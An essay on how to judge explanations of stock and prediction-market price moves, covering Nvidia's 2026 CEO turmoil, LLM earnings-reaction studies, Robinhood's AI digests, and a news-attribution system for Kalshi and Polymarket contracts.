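The shares had fallen when Huang left. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reported the fall on the morning of 12 November. Tangermann (2026), in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, wrote that the shares were down more than 14 percent at the opening and about 7 percent soon afterwards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) covers the five trading days to 13 November. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose over those days, so a falling market can't explain Nvidia's loss, though the period also includes some of the revelations that led to the resignation.

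Nvidia made up its whole loss from the previous week in one day, while the market recovered only a little over half of its own. Nvidia had fallen nearly 23 percent, so it had to rise about 30 percent to get back to where it started. Regression to the mean makes some recovery after such a week unsurprising, and the futures suggest that one had begun, but a rebound alone may not explain why Nvidia recovered so much more of its loss than the market did.

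Choe (2026), in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, reported that Nvidia fell again the next day. Since reversals are more common after moves that lack real news, some of Monday's gain may have been overexcitement. The fall casts doubt on whether Huang's return justified a trillion dollars, but hardly on whether it set off the rise.

It is still unknown how much each part of the news contributed to the jump. According to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026), Nvidia also announced that, after input from senior US officials, the board was confident that Huang posed no national-security risk. Trump then posted that the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Investors may have valued Huang's talent, the end of the uncertainty, or the government's approval.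 One fund manager quoted that day stressed that Huang was uniquely important, and another stressed the uncertainty. An event study can't separate these effects, because so much of the news arrived together.

A good assistant would say that Nvidia jumped because its board brought Huang back. It would express uncertainty only about how much of the rise his return caused, which was probably two-thirds or more. If it replied only that correlation is not causation, it would withhold a cause that the evidence supports.

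### Ordinary earnings days

People more often ask about a company whose shares moved after it published quarterly results. If the shares drop 9 percent within minutes of the results while the market is flat, the results almost certainly caused the drop, but it is much harder to tell which part of them did.

The standard measure is the earnings surprise, the gap between a company's profit per share and analysts' average forecast. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* reports that the earnings surprise explains only about 5 percent of same-day moves. Adding other measures that researchers have developed over the decades raises the total to only about 8 percent, according to the University of Chicago's *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*.

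In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) tested whether language models could do better. They had models predict the market's reaction from transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present the results and take analysts' questions. They used new announcements as they came out, because a model's training data might include how shares moved after older ones. In *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*, LeCompte (2026) gives the sample as 1,849 announcements from the fourth quarter of 2025.

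Together, the models' predictions and the earnings surprise explained between 11 and 16 percent of the variation in returns. Summaries about 28 times shorter than the transcripts did nearly as well. Koijen and Levy then tried two trial-and-error methods of improving the models' instructions. One of them, GEPA, cut the average squared error by about 30 percent during training, but mostly by correcting the models' tendency to overestimate how much investors would welcome good results. Its instructions included the advice to assume that good news is already "priced in" and that record profits with 20 percent growth usually deserve a neutral prediction.

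The other method, Agentic Context Engineering, builds a rulebook from past successes and errors. One of its rules was to expect a fall when a loss-making company's sales grow quickly but its losses don't shrink. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 17 to 19 percent with this method, more than double the 8 percent from earlier research. Models have improved a lot since then, and Koijen and Levy have opened the test to anyone who wants to beat their result.

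"Explains" in these figures refers to statistical fit. The measure is R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors / variance of the returns)

Predictions with an R² of 20 percent still have large errors. Suppose shares typically move 8 percent, up or down, on the day of their results. Predictions with an R² of 5 percent would typically miss by 7.8 percentage points, and those with an R² of 20 percent by 7.2. If returns and predictions both follow bell curves around zero, the better predictions get the direction right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the weaker ones.

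Some of the other 80 percent will be information in the call that the models misjudged. Investors may also have hoped for more than the analysts' published forecasts, or learned something from a competitor's call the same morning. So the 80 percent isn't all noise, and it doesn't mean that four explanations in five are false. Koijen and Levy expect that a perfect reading of the announcements would explain far more than the old measures do, though nobody knows how much. R² is also an average over all announcements, and some price moves are easy to explain. If a drug company's results reveal that its main product has failed a trial, and its shares halve, one sentence is enough to explain the fall.

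For most results, though, the evidence doesn't support a confident one-line reason. Koijen and Levy's models had to predict the move without being given it, whereas the question "why did it fall?" tells an assistant the direction. A long call nearly always contains both good and bad news, so the assistant could find a reason for either a rise or a fall, as Bloomberg did with Saddam Hussein's capture. As a safeguard, a model could predict the move from the transcript before it is given the price. If it predicts a rise and the shares fell, the assistant should say that the results probably caused the fall but that it is unclear why.

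### Six models, one headline

Different models can also disagree about whether news is good or bad. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six AI services 133,867 headlines about US companies from 2023 and 2024. Each service had to label the likely effect on the share price over the next day, week and month as good, bad or unknown. It also had to add a score from 0 to 100 and give a reason in under 30 words.

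One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Four services labelled this good for the next day's price and two labelled it bad. The output from Mistral's model cited the cash from the sale, and the output from Google's cited the lost revenue. Two of the six services used the same model, GPT-4o mini, one from OpenAI and the other through Microsoft's Azure. They gave opposite answers, with scores of 40 and 70, even though the researchers had chosen the setting that makes outputs most repeatable.

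AMC is an extreme case. All six services gave the same label for the next day on at least half of the headlines. When predicting the next week, they all agreed on fewer than a quarter, and the spread in their scores rose from about 8 points to about 15. Most of the six were small models from 2023 and 2024, so today's models may agree more often.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from differences in causal reasoning, not just chance. They took the 1,000 most disputed headlines from each year and extracted a short chain of cause and effect from every explanation. Services that chose the same label gave more similar causes (0.39 on a scale where 1 is identical) than services that chose different labels (0.30).

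This evidence is weaker than it looks. The required format put the label before the reason, so a model could have produced the label "bad" first and then a reason to justify it, like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. The prompt that extracted the chains also included the label, which may have made the chains more similar whenever the labels matched. A difference in reasoning is also an odd explanation for one model giving contradictory answers.

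The services' ratings contained some information about prices. When their average rating was one standard deviation more favourable, the share's return the next day was 0.13 percentage points higher. But those daily returns had a standard deviation of about 6 percent, so even a good reading of the headline would leave most of a typical day's move unexplained.

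## Apps that tell investors why a stock moved

Brokers and websites now explain share prices to investors who haven't asked. In 2025 Robinhood, a US stockbroker with a popular phone app, launched Cortex Digests, short AI-written summaries on the pages of widely held stocks. When Robinhood (2025) announced the British version on 19 August, it said that hundreds of thousands of customers had already used them. Lane's *Cortex Digests is here* gives the company's view of the problem, which is that a stock you own is moving and "you can't quite figure out why".

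Later that year, *Stock Pattern Assistant (SPA)* (Neela, 2025), a paper by an independent researcher, described a system that lists events beside a price move but forbids its language model to say that one caused the other. This is almost the opposite of Robinhood's approach, which risks naming causes that the evidence doesn't support. The risk with Neela's system is that it withholds causes the evidence does support.

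### What goes into a digest

Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology* lists inputs that include news from suppliers such as Benzinga and MT Newswires, research reports, analysts' ratings, live market data and the combined trading of Robinhood's customers. It also lists about ten technical indicators, most of them calculated from a share's past prices, such as the average over the last 50 days.

Technical indicators mostly restate a price move rather than explain it. A share falls below its 50-day average because its price has dropped. Some traders do sell when a price crosses such an average, so an indicator can be part of the cause. With six moving averages and several other gauges available, a digest can nearly always mention one.

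Each share's beta, which is also on Robinhood's list, could be more useful. With beta and live market data, Robinhood could subtract the wider market's part of a move, as in the event study of Nvidia. The company doesn't say whether its digests do this.

Robinhood says it applies "guardrails" to verify "factual consistency, style, and compliance". A factual consistency check should catch a wrong profit figure, but it could easily miss a real announcement wrongly blamed for a fall in the share price. In its *Cortex Digests Disclosure* (2025), Robinhood also says it has not verified third-party statements and does not guarantee their accuracy. A digest may update as often as every five minutes, but Robinhood has no obligation to correct one that later turns out to be wrong.

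The company chooses stocks mainly by how many customers view their pages, and it also covers popular exchange-traded funds and every cryptocurrency it trades. So for most of the companies with digests, a plausible story is weak evidence of why the stock moved.

### "May be moving" and "what's driving"

In the British announcement, Robinhood described digests both as summaries of "why a particular stock may be moving" and as "decoding what's driving stock price movements". Only the second phrase implies that the digests identify the actual cause. Robinhood's help page *Cortex Digests* also uses both kinds of wording, with "what may be driving" an asset's price in one paragraph and "what's driving the markets" in another.

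The help page also uses "return drivers" for the investments that changed the value of a customer's portfolio the most. That phrase doesn't need a "may", because the app can calculate how much each investment contributed. If a portfolio lost $250 and one holding lost $200, that holding accounts for most of the loss, though the calculation doesn't explain why the holding fell.

Nothing in these documents forbids a digest from reporting that it found no cause, but Robinhood doesn't describe such a digest. It says that a breaking story prompts a new digest outside the usual schedule, and that the frequency of updates depends on how much relevant news there is. It doesn't explain what customers see when a stock falls 4 percent without any news.

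Robinhood reported that 95 percent of the US customers it surveyed loved using digests. They liked the relevant data and sources, the up-to-date information and the ease of finding what they needed. These are merits, but customers can notice them without knowing whether the explanations were right.

### An article that promises a reason

Some finance websites publish stock explanations in bulk, often under headlines ending in "Here's Why". *C3.ai (NYSE:AI) Stock Price Down 4.5%* (Rich, 2026) covers a fall on 17 June in the shares of C3.ai, a software company. The article has a byline, but its standard headings and sentiment labels suggest that software assembled much of it.

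The "Key Stories Impacting C3.ai" section lists two positive items, one neutral and two negative. The first is a report that a rally in AI and software companies had lifted the shares, which would explain a rise. One negative item is the chief executive's sale of 23,570 shares, which "may weigh on sentiment". But the sale followed a prearranged plan, was tied to a tax bill, and amounted to less than 0.4 percent of average daily trading volume. The other is analysts' low average rating. The latest analyst reports in the article were almost two weeks old, and two of them included raised price targets.

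Rich doesn't connect any of the five items to the fall, so a reader who clicks to learn why the shares fell won't find out.

When the article came out, around 12:40 in New York, about 1.4 million shares had traded, which Rich describes as 78 percent below the average session. That compares half a day with whole days, but trading was still light. Important company news usually brings heavy trading, so "no identifiable cause" would have been a reasonable provisional answer. We would also want to know what the market did that morning, because C3.ai had a beta of 2.04, so a 2.2 percent fall in the market would be enough to account for the whole drop.

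### How Stock Pattern Assistant works

SPA uses a share's daily closing prices to label each day up, down or flat, and joins consecutive days with the same direction into a "run". It then matches each run with every event dated from two trading days before the run through two trading days after it. Finally, a language model receives the run's dates, direction and size, along with the events, and writes a short description.

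Neela's instructions tell the model to use only this data, make no predictions and "not infer causality". The model may write that a fall "coincided with" an announcement, but not that the announcement caused it.

Every step before the language model follows fixed rules, so the same data always produce the same runs. This makes SPA easy to audit, but the runs may still be meaningless. Neela tried it on four US companies between June and December 2025, which gave about 126 daily price changes for each. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

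| Series | Number of runs | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 57 | 2.21 |
| Nvidia | 70 | 1.80 |
| Charles Schwab (broker) | 75 | 1.67 |
| Progressive (insurer) | 63 | 2.00 |
| 126 tosses of a fair coin | 63.5 on average | about 2 |

A series of 126 coin tosses would give between 52 and 75 runs about 95 percent of the time. All four companies are within that range, with Schwab right at the edge, so chance could explain their results. Neela treats the differences as characteristics of the companies, and finds "persistent momentum regimes" in Progressive's shares. Progressive's longest fall lasted eight days and Apple's longest rise lasted seven, but the longest streak in 126 coin tosses is also typically about seven.

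The rule for attaching events has a bigger problem. Because the window extends past the end of a run, SPA can attach an event that happened two days after the move ended. Such an event can't have caused the move unless traders knew of it in advance. SPA also attaches each event to every run that touches the five trading days centred on it, and neighbouring runs nearly always go in opposite directions. If each day's rise or fall were a coin toss, all five days would go the same way only one time in 16. The other 15 times, SPA would attach the same event to both a rise and a fall, much as Bloomberg did with Saddam Hussein's capture.

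### Causes without causal words

Some of SPA's sample descriptions imply causes despite the ban. One calls Apple's seven-day rise, which had no events near it in the data, "persistent market momentum rather than a reaction to discrete announcements". "Momentum" here is little more than another name for the rise, and the data don't rule out a reaction to news. Neela used curated sample data representing typical announcements, not a live news feed, so the absence of an event shows only that the sample didn't contain one. The same limitation applies to Neela's conclusion from Nvidia's 13.66 percent gain over five days that strong moves don't always need a catalyst.

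In another example, Schwab's shares fell 3.37 percent in two days. Neela describes the accompanying event as a partnership announcement in one place and a policy announcement in another. The error is easy to miss because either announcement sounds like plausible background to the fall.

The ban on causal words also hides good explanations. If SPA had covered Nvidia on 23 November 2026, it would have had to write that the jump "coincided with" Jensen Huang's return. It would use the same words for a minor partnership announced two days after a 1 percent fall. Readers could not tell a cause supported by strong evidence from a coincidence.

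Neela did not study how people read these descriptions, and the interpretability scores come from an internal rubric. The closest evidence comes from *Rumors and stable-cause attribution in prediction and behavior* (2002), in which the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia showed participants in a simulated stock market rumours that had no relation to the price changes. The participants still came to believe that the rumours caused price changes the next day. A rumour is more vivid than an entry in a list of dated events, so SPA's dry wording may have a weaker effect. But given this result, avoiding the word "caused" is unlikely to be enough to stop readers from seeing a cause.

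### What explanations do to trading

Explanations for random price moves can lead investors to lose money. Suppose a share price moves randomly around $100. An investor who sees only the price may buy at $95 and sell at $105, making a profit. Another who reads that the price fell to $95 because the company is losing customers may expect it to keep falling and sell, then buy again at $105 after reading a cheerful explanation for the rise.

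The psychologist Paul Andreassen studied this effect in experiments published in 1987 and 1990. People who saw news that seemed to explain price changes expected the changes to continue, and their trading suffered. His work is now best known through retellings, which differ in their details. forexop's *Information Overload* describes two groups of MIT business students who saw prices, only one of which also saw news, and reports that the group without news did far better on average. *Attention Response*, from the investment firm Brandes, describes three groups and places the study at Harvard. They may be describing different experiments, since Andreassen ran several. The finding that such news hurt trading is more reliable than any figure given in a retelling.

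DiFonzo and Bordia (1997), in *Rumor and prediction*, ran two trading simulations. They gave people news in one, and published and unpublished rumours in the other. Every group was less inclined to buy low and sell high, the profitable strategy in the game, than people who received neither. Participants rated the rumours as not credible and said they hadn't been influenced, but they traded on the rumours as if they were news.

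That result is a reason to doubt that disclaimers work. Robinhood warns that it hasn't verified third-party statements, but people in this experiment already distrusted what they read and acted on it anyway. The experiment didn't test written warnings, so we can't be sure they would fail in an app.

In a second experiment in the 2002 work, a computer tutorial taught some participants to attribute price changes to stable forces and others to attribute them to unstable ones. The first group was more likely to expect trends to continue, and strayed further from buying low and selling high. Because the researchers controlled which lesson people received, this is good evidence that the kind of cause matters. A digest that wrongly attributes a fall to "weak demand" may therefore do more harm than one that wrongly blames a single large seller.

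All these results depend on a market where price moves tend to reverse. Boudoukh and colleagues found that real share price moves don't always reverse, especially after relevant news. So it is sensible for an investor to expect an explained move to last if the explanation is right. The experiments measure the cost of believing a wrong explanation.

Later findings are mixed. In *Does more detailed information mean better performance?* (2014), Shang, Brooks and McCloy had 54 postgraduates trade a single share whose price imitated BP's around the 2010 oil spill. Everyone read the facts of an accident, and half also read analysts' forecasts that the company would cancel its dividend and the reasons behind them. The extra information made no difference to returns, holdings or trading volume.

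Both groups had news and the analysts' forecasts were accurate, so this study isn't a replication of Andreassen. It also had just 27 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large difference in returns, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Still, it suggests that explaining a real event need not hurt investors.

Evidence from real markets suggests that commentary affects prices. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2011) used the Wall Street Journal's rotation of columnists, which determined who wrote on a given day regardless of the news. Adding the columnist's identity to the usual predictors of the Dow Jones index's daily returns increased the share of variation explained by about 35 percent. That is a relative increase, which can be small in absolute terms, such as from 2 percent to 2.7 percent. Still, the same news seems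 to have moved prices differently depending on who interpreted it.

### When a model writes the explanation

Few studies have tested AI-written explanations on investors directly. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) came fairly close in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*. They gave three experienced investors market reports from professional news channels or OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked them to trade only the stocks they felt confident about. Some reports were morning summaries, and others were written after the market closed to interpret the day's moves.

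Investors answered correctly about 37 percent of the time with morning summaries written by journalists and 46 percent with those written by GPT-4o. With closing reports, they were correct 47 percent of the time when journalists wrote them and 55 to 58 percent when GPT-4o did, depending on how the researchers had selected the stocks. Part of the improvement with GPT-4o's closing reports comes from one investor who scored 75 percent in a single condition. No person or model consistently beat random choices using the morning summaries alone.

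GPT-4o's morning summaries also made people sell less. They made an average of 1.36 sales with the journalists' version, compared with 0.96 or 0.56 with the model's. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI-written text may lean towards good news. The choice of stocks could also explain the difference, because one of the two methods favoured shares with high volatility, heavy trading and large imbalances between institutions' purchases and sales.

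The study leaves Andreassen's question open because it had only three investors, and none of them traded without a report. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Takehiro Takayanagi and others, in which reports written by GPT-4 swayed investors' choices, especially those of novices. Novices are an important part of the audience for digests, which Lane recommends to "first-timers" who lack confidence because they don't know what moves markets.

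AI tools may also confirm what investors already believe. *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* (LeCompte, 2026) describes an online experiment by Cara Damm and colleagues, who concluded that language models bring more people into the stock market but also strengthen their tendency to seek confirmation. Someone who already thinks a company is in trouble might ask whether its lawsuit explains today's fall, and get a fluent answer saying that it does.

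### Why investors may still be better off

People will look for a reason for a stock's move whether or not their broker gives one. Li's *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact with your GenAI* describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about stocks that users asked a large Chinese AI service. Many users wanted to know why something had happened or what it would lead to, while only 3.3 percent of the questions included a request for a summary.

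Without a digest, some of these people would turn to rumours. HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors* reports Daniel Schmidt's finding that even rumours nobody can verify drive trades when short-term investors dominate a stock. A broker can at least choose better sources. Robinhood (2026) says its newer chat assistant uses licensed news and research and cannot access social media or the open web.

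Editorial control seems to matter for AI-written material too. In *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written posts helped prices reflect information on Seeking Alpha, a curated investment site, but on r/WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum, they amplified trading on noise.

Besides keeping people away from rumours, good analysis can help prices adjust to company results. Talking Biz News reported that Nicholas Guest found this effect in Wall Street Journal earnings stories from 2004 to 2015 that contained more analysis. Stories that mostly repeated the company's own wording helped less. A digest that brings together several sources within minutes could give ordinary investors some of this benefit. For Nvidia on 23 November, one sentence about Huang's return would have given a customer the right cause without a long search.

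However, an AI service's explanations may mostly reflect what investors already think. Li reports that more favourable answers coincided with higher abnormal returns on the same day, but doesn't claim that the answers moved prices. Wu Fan, a co-author, told CUHK Business School that the technology "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". If so, a service will tend to find good news when a share is rising and bad news when it is falling, which makes its explanations sound more convincing than they should.

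Li also found that users were less likely to continue when answers were long or packed with references. That gives companies a commercial reason to leave out the evidence and the doubts. But an honest answer can be short. C3.ai's shareholders could have read "down 4.5 percent in light trading, and we found no news that explains it", which is shorter than the list of five stories.

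## Matching news to moves in prediction markets

In prediction markets, people trade contracts on specific events, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates in December. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A move in a contract's price therefore has fewer possible causes than a move in a share price, which almost any business news can affect. The two leading exchanges are Kalshi, which a US government agency regulates, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain.

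Since each contract covers one question and has a new price every day, researchers can collect thousands of moves and look for the news behind each. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. Unlike most systems of its kind, it can leave a move unmatched if it finds no article that explains it.

### Reading a price as a probability

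A trader who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and can buy the contract for 60 cents expects to make 10 cents on average. Purchases like this push the price towards 70 cents, which is why people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60 percent.

How well a price measures probability depends on the market's calibration. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested calibration with 353 million trades on both exchanges and found that political prices were too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, political contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89 percent of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out only 69 percent of the time. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's sports prices matched the results well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near its end. A five-cent rise is therefore good evidence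 that traders became more confident, but only a rough guide to how much more likely the event became.

Many contracts also have a deadline, so their prices reflect both whether traders expect something to happen and when. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, give the example of the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, while one with a deadline of 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely by the end of the year, but unlikely within the week.

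A contract's price can move without any news as its deadline approaches. If a strike had been equally likely on each of the seven remaining days, the 20-cent contract should have lost about 2.6 cents after one quiet day, because there was one less day on which a strike could happen. The correct explanation for that fall is that a day passed without a strike, which newspapers don't report.

### A system with a "null event"

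For each daily price change, Yu and colleagues' software searches a news service for keywords from the contract's question and keeps up to 30 articles from the three days before the later price. It kept an average of about 11 articles for a Kalshi contract and 13 for a Polymarket one. It also adds a "null event" to the candidates, which stands for the possibility that none of the articles drove the change.

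A language model called the forward attributor then estimates how likely each candidate is to be the driver. It sees the news and about two weeks of prices, but not the price it is helping to forecast. A second model, the Social World Model itself, predicts how far the price would move if a given article were the driver. For the null event the predicted change is always zero. The full forecast is a mixture of these predictions:

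P(next price | past prices, news) = Σ P(next price | past prices, candidate i) × P(candidate i is the driver | past prices, news)

To produce a single best guess of the price, the system multiplies each predicted change by the probability of its article and adds the results to today's price. The sum includes every candidate, including the null event. In a contract on a meeting between Trump and Putin, the forward attributor gave a probability of 0.583 to an article about a Russia–Ukraine peace deal, and the second model predicted that this news would add 12 cents. The article contributed 0.583 × 12, or about 7 cents. The system measures each predicted change against a baseline of no change, much as an abnormal return is measured against the wider market.

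The system also needs examples of causes to learn from, but nobody has recorded which article moved which contract. Yu and colleagues generated these examples with another language model, a hindsight attributor. It is given the price change and rates each article separately from 0 to 100 as a cause of it. The forward attributor learns to predict these ratings without access to the price change.

A formula converts the ratings into probabilities. A rating of 95 becomes odds of 95 to 5, or 19. The null event always has odds of 1. Then:

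probability of an article = its odds / (1 + the sum of all the articles' odds)

If only one article has a rating above zero, and that rating is 95, the article gets a probability of 95 percent and the null event gets 5 percent. Yu and colleagues chose this method because simply scaling the ratings to add up to 100 percent would give all the probability to the articles, even if there were only a few weak ones.

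Many weak articles can together receive more probability than the null event. The instructions reserve ratings from 10 to 39 for articles on the right topic with no specific causal mechanism. Thirteen articles rated 10 would have combined odds of 1.44, so together they would receive 59 percent of the probability and the null event 41 percent. Heavier press coverage of a subject therefore makes the system less likely to answer "none of these".

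The null event is close to what an assistant means by "no identifiable cause". It covers noise and the passing of a quiet day, but also a real cause that the news search missed. Some methods don't allow this answer. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, assume that one of two sequences of events, such as alarms in a telephone network, caused the other, and use a language model to work out which. This assumption may be reasonable for an engineer who already knows that two faults are linked, but it would be a bad one to make about a price and a news story.

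### One event per move

One of the two simplifying assumptions Yu and colleagues make is that a single event drives each change. They argue that this suits prediction markets, where large moves usually coincide with one prominent public event.

The system fails when two pieces of news arrive together. When Yu and colleagues tested it on a contract about a Japanese rate rise, it predicted a gain of 14 cents from a signal by the central bank's governor and 10 cents from the absence of objections by government ministers. If both stories came out on the same day and the forward attributor assigned them equal probabilities of being the driver, the forecast would be the average, 12 cents. But if both mattered and their effects added up, the price should rise by 24 cents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on such days may also attribute the effect of both stories to one.

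The probabilities are easy to misread for the same reason. In the Trump–Putin example, 0.583 is the probability that the peace deal was the one driver, not the share of the change that the deal caused. An assistant that reported it as a share would be making up a figure.

### News that depends on the market

The second assumption is that the news is independent of the market once the system has taken recent prices into account. Yu and colleagues think this usually holds, particularly for scheduled announcements, but is weaker when the market itself makes news.

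Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, studied that weaker case by looking for moves of at least five percentage points that came with heavy one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, news articles quoted the market's odds about 33 percent more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. Among contracts where trading had a detectable effect on the price, a five-point move typically came with only $21,773 of trading. So one wealthy trader could move a price, a journalist could write about the new odds, and a system could then attribute the move to the article.

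This should be rare in most markets, because only about 1.4 percent of such moves were followed within a week by press reports quoting the odds. The rate was about 7 percent for the most prominent markets, which are also the ones people are most likely to ask about. Ibrahim and Zaki stress that their figures don't show that journalists were reacting to prices, since the same event could have caused both the price move and the coverage.

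Traders can also learn of an event before any newspaper reports it. Fan and colleagues dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first report on the web. Of the events whose main contract was trading, 56 percent had it priced at 50 cents or more a day before that report, and 78 percent did a minute before. Some of this late rise may come from earlier reports that their searches missed. Otherwise, much of the price move came before the article that seems to explain it.

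The system's three-day window gives limited protection against this mistake. An article qualifies if it came out before the later day's closing price, so an article published at six could be matched to a price jump that happened at noon. More precise dating is hard to get. *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that the moment 24 hours before a contract's settlement, used as a substitute for the time of the news, did not line up with the events.

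### Bank of Japan and Ethereum

Yu and colleagues give one attribution that they believe and one that they don't. The first concerns a contract on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by about a quarter of a point in December 2025. The price rose from 0.690 to 0.844, and the hindsight attributor gave a score of 0.95 to an earlier article reporting that the bank would consider the "pros and cons" of an increase.

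This is a plausible cause. The article came before the move, it concerned the decision the contract was about, and a central bank that discusses a rate rise in public is often preparing people for one. But the headline alone would also have fit a fall in the contract's price, since a bank weighing the pros and cons may decide against a rise. To be confident, we would want to know whether the contract jumped within minutes of the bank's statement, and whether the yen and Japanese bond yields moved at the same time. Without that evidence, an assistant should say only that the news probably caused the move.

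The second contract was on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. The contract's price fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The hindsight attributor gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat.

The data end in January 2026, so the contract had at least eleven months left to run. One day of flat trading slightly reduces the chance of reaching a distant target, but not by enough to justify a fall of almost ten cents. The recovery also suggests that no lasting news caused the fall. A large order in a thinly traded contract is a more plausible explanation, but still a guess.

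The attributor also named the same article as the cause of moves in several other Ethereum contracts. Good news for Ethereum can move contracts in opposite directions, since it should raise a contract on Ethereum reaching $6,000 and lower one on it falling to $2,000. But the attributor named the article whichever way each contract had moved, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it was responding to the shared topic.

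### Is it easier to find a cause in hindsight?

Yu and colleagues say that attribution is "far easier in hindsight", and that a model given the outcome can reliably identify which article explains it. This is partly right, because if one article should have raised the price and another should have lowered it, learning that the price rose is a good reason to favour the first.

But that comparison is only between the two articles. It helps much less in deciding whether either of them mattered, because hindsight also makes any story that fits look right. Suppose that none of a day's 13 articles had any effect, but each had an independent one in ten chance of seeming to fit the move. The chance that at least one would fit is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75 percent. An attributor that accepted any good fit would then name a false cause on about three-quarters of such days.

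The instructions to the hindsight attributor are meant to prevent this. They include six worked examples and guidance that most articles deserve a low score and that zero is acceptable. They also include three sensible questions about each article: whether it would push the price in the observed direction, whether the price would have moved anyway, and how the news would have changed traders' beliefs. But the instructions begin by describing the task as a search for the causal factor behind the change, and they state that every change the model sees "warrants causal analysis". The model can also only judge what seems plausible, because nothing in the article or the price history can show what the price would have done without the news.

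Asking about direction can also exclude real causes, because an article that points the wrong way must get a score of zero. Prices sometimes fall on good news because traders had hoped for better. The model can also get the direction wrong. In another test, the Social World Model predicted that record corporate profits on a weak yen would lower the chance of a Japanese rate rise by 13 points. Yu and colleagues think the chance should have gone up, because a weak yen makes imports more expensive and adds to inflation. A hindsight attributor that made the same error would reject a true cause.

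The results depend heavily on which model does the judging. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, found a cause in the news for 11.9 percent of the price changes. A smaller version, with 32 billion, found one for 47.8 percent. The two must therefore have disagreed about whether the news contained a cause for at least 35.9 percent of the changes. The larger model is probably the better judge, but we can't infer from that how often it is right.

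### What would count as validation

Yu and colleagues publish the formula, the training settings and the full instructions, so others can repeat the work. They do not report checking any of the attributions against independently established causes. They present the absence of human labelling as an advantage, and it does make the method cheap. But it also means that the only evidence for the attributions is indirect: how well the trained system forecasts prices.

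The system correctly predicted the direction of 84.5 percent of the Kalshi changes and 68.5 percent of the Polymarket changes that the larger hindsight attributor had linked to news. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reading the same news, got 71 and 53 percent right. The test favours the system because the hindsight attributor selected those changes after seeing the outcome, and one of its criteria was that the article should point in the direction the price had gone. Any forecaster that reads such articles sensibly should do well on them, even if the articles didn't cause the price changes.

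On all the test data, the system's average error was larger than that of predicting no change, by 1 percent on Kalshi and 14 percent on Polymarket. It got the direction right 59 percent of the time on Kalshi and 54 percent on Polymarket. PatchTST, a forecasting model that uses no news, got the direction right 59 percent of the time on Polymarket.

Another drawback of the direction score is that it counts a forecast of "no change" as wrong whenever the price moved. When Yu and colleagues replaced the forward attributor's probabilities with those from hindsight, the system usually predicted no change, and its direction score fell to 19 percent on Kalshi and 11 percent on Polymarket. Yet its average error also fell on both exchanges. Part of that improvement came from seeing the answer, but a developer who chose between systems by the direction score would pick the one that names a driver more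 often.

One result suggests that the hindsight attributor misses real causes. On Polymarket, about ten randomly selected articles could lead to better forecasts than the ten it ranked highest. Yu and colleagues expect news to matter less on Polymarket, where 42 percent of large moves reversed, compared with 17 percent on Kalshi.

Another easy check would be to give the hindsight attributor the same articles but tell it that the price moved the other way. If it found a cause just as often, its ratings would mostly measure how easily an explanation can be made to fit a price move.

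### Do models check the dates?

A move can be attributed to an article only if the article came before it, and models usually have the dates they need to check. *Put the World Back* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use those dates.

In one task, models read the events of a basketball game in order, with one missing, and chose which of four events filled the gap. GLM-5.3-Flash was right 97 percent of the time. When the researchers deleted all the clock times, its accuracy was still 95 percent, because it could tell where to look from the order of events and a mark in the table of scores. When they gave events the wrong times, accuracy fell to 87 percent, and the model noted the conflict in a way that affected its answer in only 1 percent of runs. The original 97 percent is therefore very little evidence of whether the model was using the clock.

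In a harder task, models could no longer use order as a clue. They read six to eight news summaries, a series of scores from −10 (conflict) to +10 (cooperation), and a list of times in random order. They had to choose the true order of events from four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| What the researchers did to the times | GLM-5.3-Flash | Anthropic's Sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|
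| Left them correct | 52% | 66% |
| Changed dates to hours since the first record | 40% | 55% |
| Attached the wrong times to events | 32% | 59% |
| Removed them | 12% | 43% |

The 12 percent is below chance because many runs reached their text limit before choosing an option, which counted as wrong. Sonnet-5 probably did better without dates because the events were in its training data.

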